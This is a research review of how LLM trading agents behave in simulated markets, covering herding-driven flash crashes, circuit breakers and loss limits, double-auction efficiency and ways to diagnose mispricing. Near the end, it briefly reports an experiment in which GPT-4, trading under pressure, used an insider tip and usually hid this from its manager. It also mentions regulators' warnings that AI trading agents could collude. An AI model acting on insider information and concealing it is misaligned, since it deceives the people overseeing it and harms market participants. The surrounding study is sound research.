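It takes more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,000 agents caused a crash in at most 24% of runs, but 1,500 caused one in every run. Wang and Saxena compare this with the more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents that the broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026. About 1% of those accounts would be enough to cause a crash in the deeper market, but only if they all held the same share and made decisions as one model does.

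### When the fall itself triggers the sales

A crash can also grow without any false news. Wang and Saxena simulated a trader selling 220,000 shares in five minutes. The sale alone lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the US flash crash of 2010. The price fell by 13.8% with 200 DeepSeek agents in the market, 17.3% with 400, and 23.7% with 800.

In one run with 400 agents, the large seller had pushed the price down to about $91 by the time the agents' own sales began to arrive. Those sales took it to $82. Each agent had seen a falling price and a growing loss, but could not tell whether the share had become less valuable or other traders were just selling. Each sale then created positive feedback by lowering the price for agents that had not yet decided, making them more likely to sell too.

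The same agents could turn a minor fall into a crash. A 2.6% fall became a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. Gemini agents bought part of the dip, so it took 800 of them to cause a crash in 92% of runs. Luna agents made no difference, because they ignored price changes.

Some of these figures rest on only nine answers from each model for each combination of price change, position and news. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the 2010-sized crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between about 16% and 18%. For 800 Gemini agents, however, the share of runs in which a small fall became a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

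When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the 2010-sized crash deepened to 35.9%, because they sold into the fall sooner. Mixing the three models reduced the crash to 12.8%, since a third of the agents then behaved like Luna. With five different investing styles, 200 DeepSeek agents rarely caused a crash after a false report. But the styles included a momentum trader, and 400 Luna agents, which had been harmless with a single prompt, now turned every small fall into a crash.

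### Which safeguards worked

Wang and Saxena tested four safeguards. One imitates Limit Up-Limit Down, a rule on US exchanges that keeps a share's price within a band around its recent average and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. The other three restrict the agents. An automatic freeze blocks their new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. A confirmation rule lets agents act on news only if a second source reports it.

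The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False report | Small sell-off | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange-style pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Confirmation rule | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Loss limit | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

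The exchange-style pause did not start in any of 300 runs with a false report. It compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, so the average falls too. If the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the bottom of the 5% band around it is $91.96, so the price falls 8% without starting the pause. In the 2010-sized crash, the pause started about twice per run, but the agents still deepened the fall.

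The automatic freeze works because it reacts to a much smaller movement. It compares the fall over one minute with what is normal in a calm market, and here a fall of well under $1 is enough to trigger it. It also runs on fixed rules, so it doesn't have to wait for an LLM to answer and can stop most of the orders before they reach the market.

The loss limit prevents the agents from deepening the 2010-sized crash because DeepSeek sells mainly when it is already losing money, and the limit stops it from trading then. The limit is less effective against a false report, because agents that act early sell before they have lost anything.

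A loss limit should stop the agent without selling its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss order, which sells automatically when the loss reaches 3%. It caused the price to fall by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits, which triggered more sales. In this market, a stop-loss was worse than no safeguard, even though it is a standard way to protect a single investor.

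Halting looks especially good in a market where the price always returns to $100, so Wang and Saxena also tested true bad news that lowered the share's value by 8%. Without safeguards, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who held on. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But this news arrived all at once. If a company's troubles came out over several days, an agent that couldn't sell might lose more.

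The freeze also interrupts normal trading. In an hour without any shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents.

Some of these protections already exist for other trading programs. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. None of the 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that works without the LLM. These are research prototypes, and a broker's checks would still apply if somebody connected one to a real account. But a credit limit would probably not stop an agent from selling shares it owns.

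### Crashes in real markets

Investors caused a similar problem for each other before LLMs existed. In the 1980s, many large funds used portfolio insurance, which meant selling stock-index futures as prices fell to limit their losses. Each fund's rule was reasonable, but the funds' combined sales could push prices down further and trigger more sales. US share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987, though economists disagree about how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused.

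The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with one large seller. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account, in which a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts together. Within 13 minutes, the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

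The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices there stabilised soon afterwards. Like the automatic freeze in the simulation, the pause had a sensitive trigger. It was designed to start when a chain of stop orders was about to move the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent. But individual shares and funds kept falling, partly because the earlier drop had set off small investors' stop-loss orders. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

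Timing also mattered in the market for UK government bonds. According to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds sold about twice as many bonds over a month in spring 2026 as pension funds and insurers sold in a single week during the crisis of autumn 2022. The market kept functioning in 2026 but broke down in 2022. However, the difference in size was smaller after adjusting for the bonds' sensitivity to interest rates, and the 2026 market also had more willing buyers.

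### Buyers, timing and holdings in the simulation

Prices recover within minutes because the simulated value traders know the share is worth $100, never run out of money and buy more as the price falls. In the 2010 crash, most of the waiting buy orders disappeared, so a real crash could be deeper or last longer. With half the original number of value traders, a seller as large as the one in 2010 lowered the price by 18.4% on its own, and adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 31.6%. With twice the original number of value traders, 200 agents never caused a crash after a false report.

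The agents also act unusually close together in time. Each decides once every 240 seconds, a delay that Wang and Saxena measured in one open-source trading system. Spreading out the sales raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but doesn't remove the danger. When each agent instead had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after a false report in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%. When each sale was split into four smaller orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 still always did.

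Every agent starts with 300 shares of the same company. Varying the size of these positions made little difference. The assumption that every agent owns the stock matters more, because an agent without shares has nothing to sell. If only one agent in ten held it, a crash would take about ten times as many agents.

Most runs used recorded decisions instead of asking an LLM each time, but this probably matters less. When Wang and Saxena had Luna make a new decision for each agent after the false report, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, exactly as with the recorded decisions.

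### What regulators have said

The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI agents that trade in the same way. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets yet, but he named herding as a potential one (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was rejecting a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

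Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". She asked whether markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could restrict or halt all trading when faulty AI models cause a crash. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that such a circuit breaker would need a more sensitive trigger than the existing exchange pause.

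For professional firms, this danger still lies mostly in the future. The Bank of England said in July that trading firms were using more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, partly because the outputs are hard to predict. It added that firms may begin to rely on AI more directly for trading decisions if it starts to outperform older models in tests, and that this could increase the risk of correlated behaviour. To study this risk, the Bank is working on Project Logos, a simulated market in which LLM agents manage portfolios. Breeden said the project aims to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

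In November 2026 Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and how groups of agents interact.

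## The same kind of agents under different trading rules

Anyone who overpays for a share can hope to resell it. To rule out resale, economists study markets for goods that the buyer uses up, such as meals. As in Gode and Sunder's auctions, each buyer has a private value and each seller has a private cost. If LLM agents produce an unexpected price in such a market, a bubble driven by hopes of resale can't explain it.

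### The competitive price

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a market small enough to work through by hand, with four buyers and four sellers who can each trade one unit per period.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain if these two trade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 50 | 85 | −35 |

At any price between 65 and 70, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell. Supply equals demand, so any price in this range is a competitive price. The three trades create a total gain of 120, the most this market can produce, so allocative efficiency is 100%.

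More trades can mean lower efficiency. If the buyer at 100 buys from the seller at 85 and the buyer at 50 buys from the seller at 30, all four buyers can trade at a profit. But the total gain is then only 85, an efficiency of 71%.

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) tested whether people find the competitive price when none of them knows it. Each volunteer received a card with a private value or cost. Buyers and sellers called out prices, and anyone could accept an offer from the other side. After two people traded, they left the market until the next period, which began with the same cards and a new unit for every seller.

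Smith's first test had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with values and costs from $0.75 to $3.25. The competitive price was $2.00, with six trades. Smith measured

price dispersion = 100 × typical distance from the competitive price / competitive price

where the typical distance is the square root of the average squared distance. Dispersion fell from 11.8 in the first period to 3.5 in the fifth, so prices ended about 7 cents from $2.00.

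### Three LLMs in Smith's market

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, from September 2026, repeats this test with agents running on gpt-5.4, the smaller gpt-5.4-mini or gemini-3.1-pro. Each model is tested in ten runs, and all 22 agents in a run use the same model. The program picks an agent at random up to 300 times per round and gives it the chance to make an offer. A new bid must be higher than the best bid in the order book, and a new ask must be lower than the best ask. An agent can also trade immediately by accepting the best price from the other side.

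The table compares the first and fifth rounds.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 5.5, then 6.2 | $2.33, then $2.13 | 27.6, then 11.7 | 79%, then 91% |
| gemini-3.1-pro | 5.4, then 4.1 | $1.94, then $2.24 | 24.7, then 28.1 | 83%, then 72% |
| gpt-5.4 | 2.6, then 3.5 | $2.00, then $1.82 | 20.1, then 15.6 | 47%, then 67% |
| People | 5, then 6 | $1.80, then $2.03 | 11.8, then 3.5 | Not reported |

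Smith did not report efficiency, but his records show that in the fifth period the six buyers with the highest values traded with the six sellers with the lowest costs, which makes efficiency 100%. Only gpt-5.4-mini moved fairly steadily toward this result from round to round.

The average price can hide a badly functioning market. In the first round, gpt-5.4 agents traded at exactly $2.00 on average but achieved less than half of the possible gains. A slow start is not unusual. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis* reports that markets of 24 children went from achieving 43% of the possible gains to 95% over five periods. But the gpt-5.4 agents reached only 67%, after falling to 36% in the fourth round.

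The main cause was that agents usually improved on the best offer by one cent, a sensible habit that put them first in line and gave up almost no profit. The gpt-5.4 agents rarely accepted a price from the other side until the gap between the best bid and best ask had almost closed. One-cent steps take about 100 turns to close a $1 gap, so 300 turns leave time for about three trades. The prompt mentioned a limit on the number of orders but not its size, so agents could not judge how long they could safely wait. Smith, by contrast, called for final offers before closing each period.

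Longer rounds would probably have produced more trades. The researchers argue that slow convergence is a failure in its own right, because the market loses gains in the meantime. That is reasonable, but their choice of 300 turns determined how large those losses were.

The agents made too few trades, and those who traded were often not the ones with the most to gain. The three most valuable trades would have achieved 80% of the possible gains, but gpt-5.4 averaged 3.0 trades in the third round and achieved only 56%.

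Agents using the other two models were less patient. Gemini agents accepted a price when the gap was still about 50 cents on average. With gpt-5.4-mini, buyers accepted at a gap of about 25 cents, while sellers mostly waited for the gap to close. Over 90% of these sellers' improvements to the best ask were one-cent steps, whereas nearly 40% of buyers' improvements to the best bid exceeded 25 cents. Buyers' values and sellers' costs mirror each other in this market, so the difference must come from how the model plays the two roles. This difference is also consistent with the prices, which stayed above $2.00 in every round.

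Some individual decisions were poor. After one side made the first offer, gpt-5.4 agents on the other side almost always opened at their own value or cost, which left them no profit if someone accepted. They could have started at a price that was better for them and conceded later.

### What changed since 2024

In an earlier study, *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, Jia and Yuan (2024) ran Smith's market with ChatGPT-4 and concluded that LLMs could not reach equilibrium because they did not learn from earlier rounds.

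Their figures support a weaker conclusion. In the one session they report, every period had five or six trades, and the average price per period was between $2.02 and $2.20. These averages were about as close to $2.00 as those of Smith's volunteers, but they did not get steadily closer over the session.

Jia and Yuan also report a "coefficient of convergence" that jumped from 4.17 to 20.00 and ended at 2.67. Smith used this name for his measure of dispersion, but Jia and Yuan's numbers almost exactly match the distance in cents between the average price and $2.00. For example, the coefficient is 20.00 when the average price is $2.20. Their coefficients therefore don't measure how widely individual prices varied, and we can't compare them with Smith's.

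The 2026 study used newer models, ten runs instead of one, a record of all earlier offers, and different trading rules. Jia and Yuan's program matched any bid and ask that met, and closed a period only after three final calls had produced no new prices. Their agents could therefore be patient without running out of time, which may be why they completed more trades than gpt-5.4. Neither study ran the same model under both sets of rules, so the results don't show that newer models trade worse. But gpt-5.4-mini's falling dispersion is evidence against the claim that LLMs can't adapt between rounds.

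### Five ways to trade the same good

Chupilkin tested the effect of the trading rules by keeping the values and costs in the first table and changing only how agents traded. The agents ran on four models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model traded under each rule in ten markets of five periods.

| Rule | How agents trade | Efficiency | Trades per period | Buyers' share of the gains |
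|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits one sealed price, and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 | Less than half |
| Double auction | Agents take one turn each, in random order, to accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 | Less than half |
| Posted offers | Sellers set fixed prices, and each buyer chooses one seller | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
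| Posted bids | Buyers set fixed prices, and each seller chooses one buyer | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
| Bargaining | The program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each names one price | 56.4% | 1.91 | About half |

Prices were far below the competitive range with posted offers and far above it with posted bids. In a trade between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 30, the buyers' shares in the table would give a price of about 41 with posted offers and about 90 with posted bids. Bargaining produced the prices closest to the competitive range but the lowest efficiency.

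The side that set the prices did badly, probably because its members competed to be chosen. Human markets do not always work this way. Ketcham, Smith and Williams (1984), in *A Comparison of Posted-Offer and Double-Auction Pricing Institutions*, found that prices tended to be higher when sellers posted offers than in a double auction.

Smith found lower prices in an early test where only sellers could name a price. Five buyers paid $2.69 or more in the first period, then saw the price drop to $2.00. They refused high offers after that, and average prices stayed below the competitive price of $2.25. But Smith's sellers could keep lowering their offers during a period, while Chupilkin's had to set one price and keep it. The 1984 experiments are therefore the closer comparison, and in those, people's prices moved in the opposite direction from the LLM agents' prices.

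With posted prices, efficiency was low mainly because there were too few trades. Buyers choose at the same time, so several may pick the cheapest seller, who has only one unit. Each choice is sensible, but all except one of those buyers can end up buying nothing. Letting buyers choose one after another would avoid this.

In the double auction, missed trades can't explain the whole loss. If the most valuable trades had always happened first, an average of 2.42 trades would have given an efficiency of at least 80%. Some of the wrong agents must therefore have traded, as in the example with four trades.

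### How much comes from the rules?

To see the effect of the trading rule alone, suppose that under both rules every buyer bids 20 below its value and every seller asks 20 above its cost. In the call market, the two most valuable trades still happen, and efficiency is 96%. In bargaining, a pair trades only if its gain is at least 40, and random pairing often puts the wrong agents together. Average efficiency is 56%, almost exactly what Chupilkin found.

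Even if every bargaining agent named its true value or cost, random pairing would limit average efficiency to about 84%. Random pairing therefore accounts for about 16 of the 44 percentage points of lost efficiency, and the agents' attempts to get a better price account for the other 28.

The call market's high efficiency is weak evidence of the agents' skill, because this kind of market can be efficient even when traders bid poorly. Chupilkin's program also lowered any bid above the buyer's value and raised any ask below the seller's cost. Gode and Sunder's random traders came close to full efficiency under a similar restriction.

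*Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (Pennanen, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to credit the trading rules. In its model, if prices and allocations in a double auction settle, they settle at a competitive equilibrium, after accounting for the money that changed hands along the way. But the proof does not guarantee that this happens within 300 turns, and how quickly agents make concessions still matters.

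Efficiency also varied widely between models under the same rule.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Posted offers | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Posted bids | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

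Differences between the rules' averages account for about 32% of the variation in this table, and differences between the models' averages account for about 22%. The remaining 46% comes from particular combinations of model and rule, plus some chance. For example, based on the averages alone, we would expect Gemini to reach an efficiency of about 71% in the double auction, but it reached only 35%.

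These percentages come from one set of values and costs, and they measure efficiency, not price. Still, they show why results from a single market aren't enough to judge how well a model trades. Gemini was the best of the four models in the call market and in bargaining, but by far the worst in the double auction.

### When agents know each other's limits

A market's rules also determine what agents know. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this in November with ten models, including some of the newest. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. The program paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

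In one version, agents knew their own value or cost and how the others ranked. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows what share of the possible gains they achieved.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

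Exact information about the other side encouraged agents to demand more. Suppose a seller with a cost of 30 knows that the buyer's value is 100. Asking for 85 is sensible if the buyer will accept a small profit. But the buyer knows the seller's cost and may bid 45 for the same reason. Because the bid is below the asking price, they don't trade and miss a combined gain of 70. In this auction, neither can try again.

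For Opus and Grok, the prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, and the agents would have achieved over 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded. The loss came from bids that were too low to meet the asks. Erdogan and colleagues had told the agents to maximise their own gains, so hard bargaining was consistent with the instructions. With exact information, sellers on every model set their asks further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten models set their bids further below their values.

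Gemini 3.1 Pro's efficiency ranged from 58% to 83% in the replication of Smith's test. It reached 97% in the sealed auction, which suggests that it can trade well with one chance and limited information. The two markets also differed in size, values and prompts, so the trading rules may not explain the whole difference.

### Why this does not carry over to shares

Smith allowed no resale, but people have since traded in experimental markets with and without it. *Retrading, production, and asset market performance* (Gjerstad, Porter and colleagues, 2015) summarises earlier experiments in which prices quickly reached equilibrium for goods that buyers consumed immediately but formed bubbles for assets they could resell. *Re-tradable Assets, Speculation, and Economic Instability* (Inoua and Smith) makes the same distinction between stable and unstable markets.

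In Chupilkin's market, buyers cannot resell, so a buyer who values the good at 70 should never pay 80. If resale were possible, that buyer could sensibly pay 80 in the hope of selling for 85 to the buyer who values it at 90. Even then, someone must eventually use the good, and no one in that market values it at more than 100. In a share market, the next buyer may also be planning to resell.

The effects of a mistake also last longer in a share market. An agent that overpays for shares starts the next round with less cash and more shares to sell, and its purchase may have convinced other agents that the price is rising. Smith's buyers, by contrast, started each period with the same card and no goods from the previous one, so they could apply what they had learned to an identical market.

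*Durability, Re-trading and Market Performance* identifies another difference, which is that each trader in a share market can both buy and sell. In *Randomized Double Auctions*, Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020) let people do both within a period. Their markets were more efficient when each person was mainly a buyer or mainly a seller, even though resale was still possible.

Sherstyuk and colleagues found that excessive trading through resale reduced efficiency when the possible gains from trade were small, but not when they were large. A share with the same expected dividends for everyone is an extreme case, because traders who are indifferent to risk have no joint gains from trading it at any price. Allocative efficiency, the measure on which many of these agents did well, therefore can't show that the share is overpriced.

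## How to find the cause of an unexpected price

When a simulated price looks wrong, the cause may be the benchmark, the agents, the rule that combines their orders, or the way each new price affects the next decisions. It helps to check these in the order in which a market produces a price, because an early fault can explain everything after it. For example, if agents value a $28 share at $50, that valuation is enough to explain why they bid $45.

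| Question | Test | Result that points to a fault here |
|---|---|---|
| Is the benchmark right? | Recalculate the share's value and try other definitions of a bubble | The price no longer looks unusual |
| Does the agent value the share correctly? | Show it the same dividend at several prices | Its valuation is wrong or moves with the price |
| Does its order follow from its beliefs? | Supply the beliefs and ask for an order | The order doesn't fit them |
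| What do the orders add up to? | Total the shares wanted and offered at each price | Errors point the same way, or a few agents dominate |
| What does the clearing rule do with the orders? | Run the same orders through another rule | The price changes although the orders don't |
| How does the new price change the next decisions? | Compare a fixed price history with a live market | The price goes wrong only when orders can move it |

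### Is the benchmark right?

A share's value depends partly on what happens to it at the end. In Lopez-Lira's market, the dividend and interest rate give a value of $28. If the organisers buy back every share after the last round, the value becomes

value = 28 + (buy-back price − 28) / 1.05^(rounds left)

A buy-back at $28 doesn't change the share's value. If the buy-back were at $56 after 15 rounds, the share would be worth about $41 at the start, so a price of $41 would be correct.

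Whether a run counts as a bubble can also depend on the definition. Saxena and colleagues applied 19 definitions to 188 runs. Fifteen required the price to stay above three to seven times the share's value for at least three, five or seven rounds. The other four required the average price to exceed 1.5 to 3 times the value. The definitions agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.85), so the choice of definition hardly affects their findings. It would matter more in a market with moderate overpricing. A share worth $28 that stayed at $50 would count as a bubble under only one of the 19 definitions.

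### Testing one agent at a time

A single-agent probe can test an agent's valuation separately from its order. A researcher takes a prompt from the actual run, changes only the market price and asks the agent what the share is worth. The answer should stay the same because the dividend has not changed. A prompt from the run is better than a newly written one because it includes the price history and the agent's own notes. A model that values a share correctly without that history may misvalue it after ten rounds of high prices.

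To test whether an agent's orders follow from its beliefs, the researcher can supply those beliefs in the prompt. Suppose the researcher tells the agent that a share is worth $28, costs $45 and will trade at $50 next round. A trader who can resell should pay up to (50 + 1.40) / 1.05, or about $48.95, so buying fits the forecast. If the researcher changes the forecast to $28, the agent should sell, and if it still buys, it isn't acting on its forecast.

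Hashimoto and colleagues let the LLM choose whether to buy or sell but set the price of each order with a fixed rule, because they wanted to avoid relying on the model's arithmetic. The same design can also help diagnose overpricing. If the overpricing disappears when a rule sets the order prices, the agents' choices to buy or sell were probably sound, and the fault was in the prices they named.

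Each probe needs many repeats because an LLM agent may make different decisions from the same inputs. Ren and colleagues describe a test that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Small models nearly always repeated their decisions, but only 20–42% of those decisions were right. Leading models repeated theirs 50–96% of the time. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage portfolios, cites evidence that LLM traders can switch between actions even with deliberate randomness turned off. It therefore measures how much an agent's results vary by chance.

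Researchers can also check whether trades respond to the market. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) delayed trades by several days and found that the agents' results got worse. If the agents had been guessing, the delay should have made no systematic difference. The trades therefore depended on current information, though this doesn't prove that the agents used it well.

### What stated reasons can show

An agent's written reasons can suggest what to test next, but they can't establish the cause. Saxena and colleagues used an LLM to classify the reasons agents gave for their forecasts. In markets with bubbles, agents more often described curved trends, such as exponential growth, and seldom based forecasts on the share's value. GPT-4.1 agents also described curved trends, but they forecast cautiously as the price rose, and no bubble formed.

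*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) distinguishes two faults. An agent's action may differ from its stated decision, or the stated decision may not follow from the agent's own reasoning. The study tested three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, at poker, where a program can check the odds behind each choice. The second fault was the main problem. A trader with this fault might calculate that a share is worth $28 but decide to buy at $45. Its order would match its decision, so comparing the two would not reveal the fault.

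Agents can also leave out the real reason for a trade. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, used an insider tip in most runs and usually hid this from its manager. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports that even placebo feedback could make agents sound more aware of risk.

A better test is to change the stated cause. If an agent writes that it is selling because the dividend is too low for the price, a large enough increase in the dividend should stop the sale.

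### Do the errors cancel out?

Once a researcher understands the individual orders, they can add them up by type of agent to see which types are keeping the price high. Heavy trading suggests that the agents disagree. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, when the standard deviation of the agents' forecasts was one unit higher, the value of the shares traded in that round was about 217 units higher.

Saxena and colleagues split forecast errors into an individual part and a common part:

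average squared error = average squared gap between each forecast and the group's average + squared gap between the group's average and the price

Suppose six agents forecast a price that turns out to be 100. If three forecast 80 and three forecast 120, the individual part is 400 and the common part is zero. If all six forecast 120, the individual part is zero and the common part is 400. The total is 400 in both cases, but the errors cancel out only in the first.

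A large common part suggests a shared cause, such as the prompt or the price history, while a large individual part suggests differences between models or randomness in their output. In single-model markets, the common part was larger for four of the five models that formed bubbles, and the individual part was usually larger for the models that didn't. In the mixed market that Saxena and colleagues ran 50 times, the common part was 41% of the total, so the six different models shared some of their errors.

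The split measures forecast errors, so it can miss mispricing completely. In a rational bubble, every forecast is correct and both parts are zero, even though the share is overpriced. One passage in the paper describes the common part as the distance from fundamental value, but the formula uses the market price.

A researcher can split the agents' squared valuation errors into a common part and an individual part. If four agents value a share worth $28 at $51, $53, $53 and $55, their average valuation is $25 too high, so the common part is 625. The individual part, which is the variance of their valuations, is 2. In a market with orders, the researcher should also consider how much each agent trades, because two rich optimists can affect the price more than six cautious agents.

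### Running the same orders through another rule

A researcher can test the clearing rule by saving the orders from one round and running them through a different rule. Any change in the price must come from the rule. This works for only one round, because a different price would have led the agents to place different orders in the next round. To measure a lasting effect, the researcher needs new runs under each rule, like those in Chupilkin's five markets.

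It also helps to run the market with noise traders alone, as Ross and colleagues did for their baseline. If the unexpected price still appears, the LLMs' reasoning isn't needed to explain it.

### Replaying prices, then letting orders count

In a replay, agents see a recorded series of prices, and their trades change their own cash and shares but not the price. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares replays with a live version in which one agent trades in a call auction against five opponents that follow fixed rules. There, each trade moves the current price and, to a lesser degree, later ones.

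Suppose a live market forms a bubble. The researcher first replays a flat price of $28 to the agents. If they bid far above $28, they don't need a rising price to start a bubble. If they behave sensibly, the researcher replays the rise from the live run. If they now buy eagerly, they are responding to the trend. The researcher then lets their orders affect the price again to see whether this response is strong enough to keep the rise going. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested the feedback between forecasts and prices by reversing it, so that higher forecasts lowered the price.

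Invented prices are safer for a replay than historical ones, because a model may remember historical prices from training. Ren and colleagues report that in one study, trading agents' returns relative to risk fell by 51–62% in periods after the model's training data ended.

### Do agents change their trading style as theory predicts?

In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a replay to study one way prices can change later decisions. Earlier research found that technical traders, who follow past prices and volumes, tend to enlarge booms and crashes, while fundamental traders, who study company accounts, steady the market. So whether agents switch between these styles could determine how a bubble develops.

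The experiment, published in February 2026, had 32 agents trade five US shares at real prices from 2024. Every ten trading days, each agent saw its own results, what the other style would have earned and how many agents used each style. It then decided whether to switch. Prompts gave each agent a different combination of four traits, so that 16 agents had any given trait and 16 did not. Theory predicts that

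- loss-averse agents keep their style after a loss;
- agents inclined to herd join the majority;
- agents sensitive to relative wealth switch when the other style earns more;
- agents sensitive to mispricing turn to fundamentals when price and value diverge.

The researchers scored how well each agent's behaviour fitted each prediction. The table shows how often an agent with the trait outscored one without it. If the trait made no difference to the score, the figure would be about 50%. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

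| Agents | Loss aversion | Herding | Relative wealth | Mispricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 84%* | 55% | 68%* | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 79%* | 54% | 59% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76%* | 55% | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79%* | 68%* | 51% | 51% |
| Rule-based agents | 78%* | 81%* | 93%* | 72%* |
| LLM agents without traits | 52% | 54% | 46% | 49% |

The last two rows are controls. Traditional agents programmed to follow the theory passed all four tests, and LLM agents that the researchers grouped at random passed none, so the method can detect these behaviours without finding them everywhere.

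Only loss aversion had a significant effect in every LLM. The two other significant results are less convincing, because twelve tests of traits with no effect would produce two or more significant results about 12% of the time. Since the prompts described the traits, the experiment mainly tests whether a personality written in a prompt changes later decisions. It provides little evidence about how these models behave without an assigned personality.

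The mispricing result is also hard to interpret because Li and colleagues calculated mispricing partly from each share's return over the following 20 days. No agent could have known that return when it decided, so even a careful fundamental trader might fail this test.

The experiment used historical prices, so no switch could affect the market. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't produce a bubble, and suggest adding a market that matches the agents' orders. If agents then kept following trends as the price moved away from value, their failure to switch could help explain why a bubble lasted.

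### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher can find a cause in live markets by changing only one model, rule or starting portfolio and running both versions repeatedly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* used 50 paired seeds for each setting. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so two runs with the same seed had the same background noise and shock.

Comparing the same run with and without a change makes small effects easier to see. Suppose the price falls by 5%, 7% and 9% in three runs, and by 4%, 6% and 8% when a safeguard is added to the same runs. The two ranges overlap, but the safeguard reduced the fall by one percentage point in every run.

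Random seeds give less control when an LLM makes each decision during the run. Saxena and colleagues could fix the randomness of models they ran themselves, but OpenAI promised only that answers would be mostly repeatable, and Google's service offered no way to fix the randomness. Even if all the randomness could be fixed, changing one order would soon change the prices and therefore the agents' prompts.

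Comparing two versions of a simulated market requires many runs of each. If bubbles form in 50% of one version's runs and 20% of the other's, a researcher needs about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many studies of LLM markets used three to six runs per version.

### Steering a market with an announced price

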